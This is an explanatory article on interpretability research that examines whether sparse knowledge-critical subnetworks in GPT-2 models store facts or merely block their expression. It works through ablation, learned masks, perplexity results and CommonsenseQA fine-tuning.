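# Whether sparse knowledge-specific subnetworks in transformers determine how models answer questions that need a fact

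## The question, and what it means to remove part of a model

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It learns this from very large collections of writing and picks up facts along the way. For example, given "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris". Any facts it has learned are stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and not in a lookup table of capitals. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to work out which weights matter for which facts. Several groups have found small sets of weights, neurons or attention heads whose removal stops a model from stating particular facts but leaves most of its other abilities intact.

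The role of such a set in normal use is less clear. Removing it may erase the fact from the model, or only block the path by which the fact reaches the output. The model may also have another path for other questions that need the fact, such as a multiple-choice question about France or a question about the river that runs through its capital.

In this literature, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A subnetwork is any chosen subset of a model's weights, neurons or attention heads. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023) calls a sparse subnetwork "knowledge-critical" if removing it suppresses a chosen set of facts (the target facts) but leaves other facts (the control facts) and general language ability nearly unchanged.

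### How a transformer arrives at "Paris"

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the design behind most current language models. Given "What is the capital of France?", a transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI on which much of the early work relied, has about 50,000 of them. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vectors instead of replacing them. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector for token *i* after layer *ℓ* is

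$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and *m* that of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Only attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A head gives each earlier position a weight and adds up a transformed mixture of the vectors there, so information about "France" can reach the end of the question, where the answer has to appear. An MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron detects a pattern and adds a particular vector to the stream, adding more of it when the pattern is more strongly present. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised case in which a neuron responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" occurring together and adds the direction for basketball. In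 real models, a feature is usually spread over many neurons, each of which serves many features.

After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. A common measure of confidence is the perplexity of the correct answer. For a one-token answer, this is one divided by the token's probability, so a probability of 0.25 gives a perplexity of 4, the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. For a set of facts, researchers take the geometric mean of the perplexities.

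Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, decoded the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium layer by layer to see where a country's name gives way to its capital. On a question about Poland's capital, the leading candidate after layer 18 was "Poland", and the MLP of layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw". They then inserted that MLP's output into runs on nonsense prompts. Each prompt repeated three random words and the name of a country, such as "China", and stopped just before the name was due again. The capital of the country in the prompt became the top candidate in 21.3% of cases. The MLP that seemed to hold "Warsaw" was therefore at least partly applying a general step from country to capital.

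Other work from the same period places the decisive step elsewhere. Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the representation at its position, and that attention heads in later layers extract the attribute needed for the answer, in about 70% of the predictions they examined. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced the capital-of-France prompt in the smallest GPT-2. They found that attention heads move "France" to the final position, where an MLP shifts the representation towards "Paris". One of those heads could already map some countries to their capitals on its own.

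These accounts conflict less than they seem to if several mechanisms work at once. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argued for this in *Summing Up The Facts*, based on Pythia-2.8b, an open research model. They identified four kinds of contribution to the correct answer's logit, most of them too weak to produce the answer alone. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still summarises recall as a sum of such contributions. The mixture also varies between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models and confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention contributed more in Alibaba's Qwen models. The location of a subnetwork in GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to where to look in Qwen.

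### Taking a part out

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per component, that marks which components to remove and which to keep. Researchers choose it by hand, by scoring components, or by training the mask itself. The number of entries depends on how finely they divide the model. The five models in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Sparsity is the share of maskable parameters left in place, so at 98.6% sparsity, 1.4% of them have been removed. The maskable parameters may be only part of the model. Bayazit and colleagues, for example, left the lower half of the layers out of their search.

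To ablate a component is to disable it by overwriting its value. Something has to stand in its place, and there are three usual choices:

- zero ablation puts in zero;
- mean ablation puts in the component's average over many texts;
- resampling puts in the value it had on some other input.

Zero is the simplest replacement value and the most arbitrary. A neuron whose activation is close to 10 on every text carries no information about France. But if later layers have come to depend on that constant, zeroing the neuron gives them an input unlike any they received in training and may spoil the answer, whereas mean ablation would change almost nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns of artificial disruption for the same reason. The choice does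 not always affect the result. Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations with means and reached the same conclusions.

A subnetwork is necessary for a fact if removing it lowers performance on that fact. Since removing anything from a model does some harm, Li and Subramani compare the drop with a random control. They remove equally many components of the same types, chosen at random from the rest of the model, and measure how much lower accuracy is when the subnetwork is removed instead. They divide this difference by the intact model's accuracy to get a necessity score. For example, if accuracy is 90% for the intact model, 80% after the random removal and 35% after removing the subnetwork, necessity is (80 − 35) / 90, or 0.5.

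A component that every task depends on will test as necessary for each of them, so a subnetwork must also be shown to be specific, meaning that removing it leaves other facts and tasks unaffected. In Li and Subramani's experiments, sets of attention heads and MLP blocks chosen for one task were often necessary for it. But ablating them lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating sets chosen for other tasks did (5.4 points with a second selection method).

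A subnetwork is sufficient if its activations alone restore the performance. Activation patching tests this by copying a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) run the model on "What is the capital of France?" and save the activations of the chosen components. They then run it with "France" replaced by a meaningless placeholder, so that the answer is lost, and write in the saved activations. If "Paris" returns, those activations were enough to restore the answer. Copying activations from the placeholder run into the original run instead amounts to resampling ablation and tests necessity.

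Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, applied all three criteria to single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. Multiplying one early neuron's activation by −3 cut the model's retention of facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 on their scale, while retention of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In the opposite test, they replaced the name of a person or place with a placeholder and switched on the matching neuron. For questions the model could answer when given the name, a correct answer was then among its top five candidates 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a different entity's neuron. Both results are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because multiplying by −3 pushes against the fact instead of just removing it, and the researchers tuned how strongly they activated the neuron for each entity.

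### Three claims

The statement that a subnetwork determines how a model answers can mean several things. In rising order of what they ask for:

1. Removing the subnetwork changes the model's answers to questions that need the fact.
2. It changes them because the fact is no longer stored.
3. The intact model normally answers those questions through that subnetwork.

A before-and-after test with good controls can establish the claim about changed answers. The claim about storage needs more evidence, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. A model stores a fact if some procedure can extract it from the weights without itself supplying the fact. A model expresses a fact if it produces that fact for a given prompt and question format.

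Even an intact model can encode a fact and still fail to answer questions about it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them. A wrong answer after an ablation therefore does not prove that the fact is gone.

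The claim about the intact model is separate, because an ablation experiment tests a damaged one. It also bears most directly on interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model does from its internal workings. Someone who wants to delete a fact, perhaps private data or dangerous instructions, needs to know whether the model still stores it, because another user may be able to restore access if the removal has only blocked expression. Someone who wants to correct a fact needs to know every route by which the model reaches it. Elhelo and colleagues warn that an edit aimed at one question format may leave the old answer in place for another.

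### A toy model with a store and a gate

A small invented model shows how the claims separate. It answers the France question by choosing among Paris, London, Madrid and Rome, and all four logits start at 0. One component, the store, adds 4 to the logit of "Paris". Another, the gate, passes the store's contribution on to the output, and it does the same for other facts about France, such as its currency. With both in place,

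$$P(\text{Paris}) = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + 3} = \frac{54.6}{57.6} \approx 0.95$$

| Design | Removed | Logit of "Paris" | P(Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store | nothing | 4 | 0.95 |
| One store | the store | 0 | 0.25 |
| One store | the gate | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two stores | nothing | 8 | 0.999 |
| Two stores | one store | 4 | 0.95 |
| Two stores | both stores | 0 | 0.25 |

Removing either the store or the gate leaves the model at chance level for four options. If the control facts are about Germany and Italy, they survive both removals, so the removals also look equally specific. Patching does not separate the two components either. Copying the gate's output from a run on the France question into a run with a placeholder restores "Paris" to 0.95, because that output already contains the store's 4. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general problem that an activation copied from a late layer includes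 the effects of the intact layers before it.

Retraining distinguishes the two removals. Suppose an experimenter retrains the gate on other facts about France, such as its currency, without mentioning Paris. If the gate was removed, this training rebuilds it, the store's 4 passes through again, and P(Paris) returns to 0.95. If the store was removed, the retrained gate has nothing to pass on, and P(Paris) stays at 0.25. Removing the gate therefore changes the answer without deleting the fact, even though the intact model uses the gate to answer. In a real model, a failed recovery would prove less than a successful one, because the retraining may have been too weak.

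If the model instead has two stores, each adding 4 to the logit, removing one lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.95. "Paris" remains the top answer, so the store looks unnecessary when judged by accuracy, even though it supplied half of the stores' total contribution. The logit still falls by 4, as it did in the model with one store. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring logit differences because contributions add up in logits, while probabilities flatten out near 1. Either store on its own would also pass a sufficiency test, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same split between sufficiency and necessity from redundancy in general.

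Even a backup component that normally contributes nothing can hide the effect of removing a store. When later components compensate for an ablated one within the same run, researchers call it self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the compensation was about 70% of the lost contribution. In the toy model with one store, a backup of that size would restore 2.8 of the missing 4 and leave P(Paris) at about 0.85. An experimenter who saw only that modest drop could easily conclude that the model had barely used the store, even though its original answer came entirely from there.

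## Finding a subnetwork with a learned mask

An experimenter can test the toy model by removing each component in turn, but the smallest GPT-2 has 117 million weights, too many to try every combination. Bayazit and colleagues (preprint 2023, EMNLP 2024) instead trained a mask that selects which weights to remove. They kept the model's weights fixed and learned the mask by gradient descent, the same procedure used to train the model.

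### The facts and the prompts

The facts came from two public databases. WordNet, a lexical database of English, supplied "is a" facts such as (chart, IsA, map). ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, supplied facts with a wider range of relations, such as (wine, MadeOf, fruit). The researchers built each set of target facts by starting from one concept, such as "location" or "fruit", and collecting facts up to three steps away from it. This gave them seven WordNet sets of 11 to 19 facts and three ConceptNet sets of 36 to 40.

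The researchers turned each fact into a sentence with its last word missing, such as "A chart is a ___". They used only facts with one-token answers, and for each fact they chose the phrasing that made the model most confident of the right answer. The control facts came from the same databases, but the researchers dropped any that shared an entity with a target set. For WordNet, they used 9,751 control facts to train the mask and 50 others to test it. They checked general language ability on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

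### From scores to a mask

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, and a mask entry that must be 0 or 1 cannot change by a small amount. Bayazit and colleagues therefore gave every maskable weight *i* a score *l*, which can take any value. At each training step they converted the score into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s_i = \sigma\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. *U*₁ and *U*₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant that controls how close *s* tends to be to 0 or 1. This is called Gumbel-sigmoid sampling. Because of the random numbers, the search tries many different masks. The chance that *s* exceeds 0.5 is σ(*l*), so a weight with a score of 0 has a 50% chance of being selected at each step, and a weight with a score of −3 has about a 5% chance.

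A threshold at 0.5 then turns *s* into a mask entry:

$$m_i = [\mathbb{1}_{s_i > 0.5} - s_i]_{\text{detach}} + s_i$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If *s* is 0.7, the bracket equals 0.3 and the total is 1, so the weight is in the subnetwork. If *s* is 0.4, the bracket equals −0.4 and the total is 0. "Detach" means that training treats the bracket as a constant when computing gradients. This method, called a straight-through estimator, lets the model run with a strict 0-or-1 mask while the scores receive gradients as if there were no threshold.

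The researchers remove the subnetwork by multiplying each weight by 1 − *m*, which sets the chosen weights to zero. The remaining model's output on a prompt *x* is *f*(*x*, m̃ ⊙ θ), where θ is the model's weights, m̃ is 1 − *m*, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

The scores cover only the attention and MLP weight matrices in the upper half of the layers. The researchers suspected that the lower layers compute basic linguistic features that all factual recall needs, and a trial on GPT-2 small supported the restriction. When the mask covered all 12 layers, an average of only 1.1 checkpoints (saved stages of training) met their criteria for a knowledge-critical subnetwork, compared with 104 when it covered only the upper six.

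### What the loss rewards

Training minimises a loss with four terms. The suppression loss applies to the target prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{U}_V \parallel f(x, \tilde{m} \odot \theta))$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they match. 𝒰 is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This term therefore pushes the remaining model to be as unsure as possible about what follows "A chart is a". For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, it expands to

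$$-\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log f_v$$

where *f* with the subscript *v* is the remaining model's probability for token *v*. The correct answer is only one of about 50,000 tokens in this sum. The term penalises any confident prediction on the prompt and does not single out the word "map".

A mask could satisfy this term by wrecking the model. Two maintenance losses guard against that, one for control facts and one for WikiText-2. Both compare the remaining model with the intact one:

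$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain}} = D_{\text{KL}}(f(x, \theta) \parallel f(x, \tilde{m} \odot \theta))$$

The sparsity loss is the average of σ(*l*) over all maskable weights, which is the share of them that a sampled mask removes on average. It keeps weights that have nothing to do with the target facts out of the subnetwork. The total is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

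The two middle terms are the maintenance losses for the control facts and for WikiText-2. Bayazit and colleagues set λ₁ to 1.5 and both λ₂ and λ₃ to 1, and raised λ₄ from 2 to 3 in the second half of training.

To see what each term contributes, they trained masks with one term missing, on three target sets with two random seeds each. They always kept the sparsity term, because without it the search stayed at its initial sparsity. The table shows the change in perplexity after they removed the resulting subnetwork from GPT-2 small.

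| Loss | Sparsity | Target facts | Control facts | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 98.6% | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| No suppression term | 99.5% | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| No control-fact term | 99.8% | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
| No WikiText-2 term | 99.2% | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

Without the control-fact term, the mask suppressed the target facts far more strongly, but perplexity on the control facts rose by about 1,700, while perplexity on ordinary text barely changed. The mask impaired answers to this kind of prompt in general, which testing on Wikipedia text alone would not have revealed.

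*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar dependence for a different method, which splits a model's weights into subcomponents. In a 12-block transformer, ablating selected subcomponents suppressed two chosen completions and left behaviour on other text almost unchanged. When the researchers ran the decomposition on the two target prompts alone, ablating the resulting subcomponents severely damaged behaviour on other text.

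### Results on GPT-2 small

For comparison, Bayazit and colleagues randomly removed the same share of weights from each weight matrix as the learned mask did. They averaged the results over all target sets and three seeds. The starting values in the table are perplexities, and the other rows show changes from them.

| Facts | Removed | Sparsity | Target facts | Control facts | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
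| WordNet | nothing (starting value) | – | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| | learned weight mask | 98.6% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| | random weights | 98.6% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| | learned neuron mask | 95.3% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| | random neurons | 95.3% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| ConceptNet | nothing (starting value) | – | 429.0 | 172.3 | 37.7 |
| | learned weight mask | 99.1% | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
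| | random weights | 99.1% | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |
| | learned neuron mask | 94.9% | +22,422.0 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
| | random neurons | 94.9% | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

On average, the learned weight masks meet the definition of a knowledge-critical subnetwork. They raise perplexity on the target facts far more than random masks do, and raise it less on the control facts. The smaller effect on control facts may come partly from how the researchers chose checkpoints. They first looked for one that raised target perplexity by at least 35 and control perplexity by no more than 5, and relaxed these thresholds only if no checkpoint qualified.

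Perplexity rose by 590.9, but the log-probability of the correct word fell by only 1.1 on average, so the word kept about a third of its probability. That probability was already low before the removal. A perplexity of 162 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6%, and the correct word ranked only about 45th on average among the model's candidates. GPT-2 small would probably have answered many of these facts wrong even without the removal. The experiment measures a drop in confidence, not how often correct answers became wrong.

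The effect also varied widely around the average. Target perplexity rose by 2,216.9 for the facts around "magnitude" but by only 62.3 for those around "building", with a median rise of 221.8 across sets. For the facts around "change", the rise ranged from 38.7 to 1,405.6 across the three seeds. The effect also depends heavily on the weights in the loss. In a small trial on two target sets, tripling the weight on suppression gave an average rise of 12,516 with no average change on control facts, while tripling the weight on WikiText-2 gave a rise of 17.3. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence of how concentrated a fact is in the model.

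The subnetworks are sparse relative to the model but very large relative to the number of facts they suppress. Each layer of GPT-2 small has about 7.08 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices, so the upper six layers have 42.5 million. Removing 1.4% of them to suppress 11 to 19 facts means removing about 600,000 weights, or roughly 42,000 per fact. For ConceptNet, the masks removed about 380,000 weights for 36 to 40 facts, or roughly 10,000 per fact. If the masks selected only the weights that hold the facts, we would expect larger sets of facts to require more weights, but the larger ConceptNet sets required fewer. Different seeds also select largely different weights for the same facts.

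### Masks over whole neurons

Most earlier work on locating knowledge looked at neurons or layers, so Bayazit and colleagues also trained masks that remove all the weights attached to a neuron together. These masks suppressed the target facts even more strongly but failed on specificity. On WordNet, they raised control perplexity by 22.2, compared with 8.3 for random neurons. No checkpoint met the researchers' criteria under any of the three loss-weight settings they tried.

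Their explanation is superposition, the tendency of a neuron to help represent many things at once. Removing a neuron because it helps with "A chart is a map" also removes its contribution to other facts. A mask over individual weights can cut some of a neuron's connections and keep the rest. The learned weight masks did this, and none removed a complete row or column of a weight matrix.

This does not show that neurons are always too coarse. Yona and colleagues found a highly specific Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, though it responds to the person rather than to a single fact. That neuron sits in an early layer, whereas Bayazit and colleagues searched only the upper half of a much smaller model.

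### Larger GPT-2 models

The researchers repeated the weight-mask experiment on three larger models, using three of the WordNet sets and two seeds per set. The figures are again changes in perplexity, with the lowest and highest of each model's six runs in brackets.

| Model | Target facts, learned mask | Target facts, random mask | Control facts, learned mask | Control facts, random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
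| GPT-2 Medium (345 million weights) | +256 (−2.5 to +816) | +32.1 | +2.5 | +9.2 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | +5,780 (+145 to +23,685) | +6.8 | +3.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | +536 (+141 to +884) | +1.6 | +3.2 | +0.1 |

Suppression works at each model size, although one run on GPT-2 Medium failed outright. There is no clear trend with scale. The average for GPT-2 Large comes mostly from one set of facts, those around "representation", for which the two seeds gave rises of 3,042 and 23,685.

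The learned mask looks less specific to the target facts in the larger models. In GPT-2 XL, removing random weights barely affects the control facts, while the learned mask raises their perplexity by 3.2 from 30.8, or about a tenth. Bayazit and colleagues call this increase negligible, and it is tiny compared with the effect on the target facts. But in GPT-2 small, the learned mask affected the control facts less than random removal did, and in GPT-2 XL it no longer does. The researchers did not test models with 7 billion or more weights, or other architectures.

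### Other wordings and spurious subnetworks

A mask trained on "A chart is a ___" might suppress "map" only for that wording. Bayazit and colleagues therefore tested the GPT-2 small masks on 20 held-out paraphrases of each relation. Target perplexity rose by 492.4 for the "communication" facts, 684.9 for "location" and 916.4 for "representation". Control perplexity rose by 3.0 for "communication" and fell for the other two. They concluded that the suppression carries over to other phrasings.

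The proportional increase in perplexity is much smaller than on the original prompts, though. The researchers had trained on the phrasings that suited the model best, and the average perplexity for target facts on the other phrasings started at 3,231. An average rise of about 700 is therefore roughly a fifth, whereas perplexity on the original prompts more than tripled for the same three sets. This comparison is rough, because a few very awkward phrasings can dominate an average perplexity. The table of paraphrase results also has no random masks to compare with. The test makes it unlikely that the masks suppress only one exact string, but it does not show that they suppress the facts equally well in any wording. A paraphrase is also still a sentence with its last word missing, a much smaller change than the multiple-choice commonsense questions that the researchers tried separately.

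Another worry is that the search has found a spurious subnetwork, a fragile combination of removals that happens to suppress the facts. The researchers reasoned that, if so, removing more weights at random should disrupt the combination and bring the facts back. They did this in steps of 0.5% of the maskable total, with five random seeds, and the facts did not return to any significant degree.

Bayazit and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, putting removed weights back in steps of 0.1%. Performance on the control facts and ordinary text got worse at first and recovered only later, instead of improving steadily towards that of the intact model. They take this as a sign that the mask had slightly overfitted to the maintenance data. Some of the removals probably offset damage done by others, in which case the subnetwork contains weights that have no particular connection to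 the target facts.

The first part of the test also cannot distinguish a store from a gate. In the toy model, removing more components at random after removing the gate does not restore "Paris" either.

### Removing a fact or blocking an answer

Three of the four loss terms compare the model's output with a reference, and the fourth counts weights. None of them measures what the model still stores. A mask can therefore reach a low loss either by removing the weights that hold a fact or by blocking or scrambling the fact before it reaches the output.

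Several details of the experiment make the second route plausible:

- The run without the control-fact term shows that a mask can do its work by general interference. It removed only 0.2% of the maskable weights, about 85,000, and that was enough to disrupt answers to this whole type of prompt. The control-fact term rules out such a broad block, but not a narrower one.
- The control facts share no entities with the target facts. A mask that blocked everything the model knows about charts would look as specific as one that removed only (chart, IsA, map). The gate in the toy model goes undetected for the same reason.
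- The mask cannot touch the lower six layers. If GPT-2 small recalls facts in the way Geva and colleagues described, early MLPs may already have put the fact in the residual stream before it reaches any weight that the mask could remove.

The location of the removed weights is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The masks removed the largest shares of weights from attention in layers 7 and 12, the first and last layers they could remove weights from. In one run, a single head in layer 7 lost about 21% of its weights. Damage to attention could well be damage to a route, but a head can also hold factual associations, like the country-to-capital head that Lv and colleagues found in the same model.

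Bayazit and colleagues mostly make the weaker claim. They describe the subnetworks as "responsible for expressing specific knowledge relationships", and call them critical because the model cannot express the facts without them. But they start from the stronger hypothesis that each piece of a model's knowledge "is encoded by a limited subset of its parameters", and in their abstract they write about removing specific knowledge from models. The perplexity results support the claim about expression but don't settle the hypothesis about encoding.

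They also tried a more direct way of looking for weights that produce a fact. In this variant the mask keeps the subnetwork and removes the other maskable weights, and training makes the correct answers as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{express}} = -\sum_{x} \log f(x, m \odot \theta)$$

Training on this loss alone found subnetworks of about 0.2% of the maskable weights. Removing them from the full model raised target perplexity by 154.0 but also raised control perplexity by 83.5, so they were not specific to the target facts. The researchers suspect that such a subnetwork can compute the fact on its own, even though the full model does not rely on it. When they added this term to their original loss, the subnetwork was again specific to the target facts, and removing it raised target perplexity by 909.2 and lowered control perplexity by 0.5. However, it took up 4.3% of the maskable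 weights, about three times as many as with the original loss alone.

The subnetwork a learned mask finds therefore depends on the training loss. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) trains masks only for sufficiency. Its masks keep weights that can predict the next token from the current one alone when nearly everything else in the model is set to zero. These subnetworks level off at roughly 10 million weights, even in models with more than a billion. Elhelo and colleagues later trained masks for a fact in one task, with separate loss terms for necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Even these three terms together would not distinguish a store from a gate, because copying the gate's output in the toy model also restores "Paris".

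## Commonsense questions after the subnetwork is removed

If a subnetwork mattered only for sentences like "A chart is a ___", we would learn little from it about how a model answers questions. Bayazit and colleagues therefore tested GPT-2 small on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge. These questions differ from the prompts used to find the subnetwork.

GPT-2 small was not trained to answer multiple-choice questions, so after removing the subnetwork, the researchers had to fine-tune the model on the benchmark's training questions before testing it. Fine-tuning can repair damage from the removal as well as teach the question format, so the results depend heavily on which weights it could change.

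### Linking questions to facts

CommonsenseQA was built from ConceptNet, so many of its questions can be traced back to a single fact. An invented question in the same style might be "Where is an office worker likely to put a briefcase?", with "desk" as the correct answer and (briefcase, AtLocation, desk) as the underlying fact.

The benchmark does not label questions with their relations, so the researchers inferred them. They looked in two subsets of ConceptNet for a relation between the question's concept and the correct answer. If they found several, they kept those that also connected the concept to one of the wrong answers, because four of a question's five answers normally share the same relation to the concept. If more than one remained, they chose one at random.

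Of the 1,221 test questions, 572 had a one-token correct answer, and the researchers found a relation for 363 of those. The other 858, called unlinked here, include 649 with longer answers and 209 for which they found no relation.

The facts behind the 363 linked questions were used as the target facts for a new mask, trained with the same losses as before. This target set is much larger than the sets of 11 to 40 facts in the earlier experiments. The control facts were the rest of one ConceptNet subset. The target facts also bear directly on the test because they contain the correct answers to the linked questions, but training never used the questions themselves or their wrong answers.

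### What fine-tuning was free to change

The researchers added a small output layer that scores each candidate answer from the model's final vector. This layer is called a multiple-choice head and is unrelated to attention heads. They then trained the model in three ways.

Head tuning trains only the new layer. Every weight in the transformer stays frozen, so the removed weights stay at zero.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also freezes the original weights, but adds a small trainable correction to weight matrices in each layer. For a matrix *W* with mask *m*, the result is

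$$W_{\text{tuned}} = (1 - m) \odot W + BA$$

Bayazit and colleagues used a rank of 16. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, *B* is then 768 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 768, so training adjusts 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. A removed weight is still zero in the first term, but *BA* can add a nonzero value in the same position. LoRA cannot restore every possible set of individual weights this way, but it may be able to restore their effect.

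Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, including the removed ones, which only start at zero.

In the toy model, head tuning could not rebuild a missing gate, but full fine-tuning could if doing so helped answer the training questions. Full fine-tuning could also relearn a missing fact if a training question depended on that fact.

### The results

The rows for the intact model give its accuracy in percent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. All figures are averages over three seeds. The random mask removes as many weights as the learned weight mask does.

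| Tuning | Removed | Development set (1,241 questions) | Whole test set (1,221) | Linked questions (363) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | nothing | 38.63 | 38.33 | 37.19 |
| | random weights | −0.47 | −1.61 | −3.21 |
| | learned neuron mask | −3.74 | −4.22 | −6.61 |
| | learned weight mask | −1.69 | −6.80 | −14.42 |
| LoRA | nothing | 50.04 | 48.64 | 48.67 |
| | random weights | −0.74 | −2.33 | −1.75 |
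| | learned neuron mask | −0.30 | +1.89 | +1.28 |
| | learned weight mask | −1.83 | −2.74 | −3.95 |
| Full fine-tuning | nothing | 44.61 | 42.33 | 42.79 |
| | random weights | +0.30 | −0.24 | +2.39 |
| | learned neuron mask | +0.38 | +2.17 | +1.47 |
| | learned weight mask | −1.50 | −5.14 | −3.60 |

Bayazit and colleagues report an average drop of 7.3 points on the linked questions after removing the weight mask. Head tuning accounts for about two-thirds of that drop. Without it, the average drop for LoRA and full fine-tuning is 3.8 points.

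Under head tuning, accuracy on the linked questions fell from 37.19% to 22.77%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The model lost 84% of its margin above chance, which had been about 17 points. It lost only 14% of its margin with LoRA and 16% with full fine-tuning. The number of correct answers fell from about 135 to 83 under head tuning, but by only about 14 with LoRA and 13 with full fine-tuning.

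### Did the linked questions suffer more than the others?

A drop on the linked questions might reflect general damage to the model. The 858 unlinked questions offer a way to check, and although the table has no column for them, their results follow from the other two columns. The change on the whole test set is the average of the changes on linked and unlinked questions, weighted by their numbers. For the weight mask under head tuning, the change on unlinked questions is therefore

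$$\frac{1221 \times (-6.80) - 363 \times (-14.42)}{858} \approx -3.6$$

The same calculation gives −2.2 points for LoRA and −5.8 for full fine-tuning. So under full fine-tuning, scores fell further on questions whose facts the mask did not target than on questions whose facts it did.

Subtracting the change on unlinked questions from the change on linked ones cancels out damage that affects all questions equally. The difference is −10.8 points for head tuning, −1.7 for LoRA and +2.2 for full fine-tuning.

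Linked questions may also react differently from unlinked ones to any damage. For example, they all have one-token answers, while most unlinked questions do not. The random mask gives an estimate of this difference because it has no connection with the target facts. Its gaps between linked and unlinked questions are −2.3, +0.8 and +3.7 points. Subtracting these from the weight mask's gaps, a calculation called difference-in-differences, leaves the part of the drop specific to both the linked questions and the learned mask.

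| Tuning | Weight mask: linked | Weight mask: unlinked | Gap | Random mask: linked | Random mask: unlinked | Gap | Difference between gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | −14.4 | −3.6 | −10.8 | −3.2 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −8.6 |
| LoRA | −4.0 | −2.2 | −1.7 | −1.8 | −2.6 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | −3.6 | −5.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 | −1.4 | +3.7 | −1.6 |

(Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

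All three differences point in the expected direction, but two of them are small compared with the likely error. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 2.6 points for an accuracy of 45% on 363 questions. The last column combines four accuracies, since the intact model's results cancel out. If their errors were independent, its standard error would be about 4.4 points. The true value is probably lower, because the same questions appear on both sides of the comparison and each figure is an average over three seeds. The published tables do not give the spread across seeds, so a better estimate is not possible. Even with the pessimistic figure, the head-tuning result is about two standard errors from zero. The results for LoRA and full fine-tuning are less than one.

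Some of the unlinked questions used for comparison probably also need removed facts. For example, a question about briefcases whose answer is "office desk" would be unlinked because of its answer's length, but it could easily depend on (briefcase, AtLocation, desk). If so, the calculation subtracts part of the effect being measured, and the real effect is larger.

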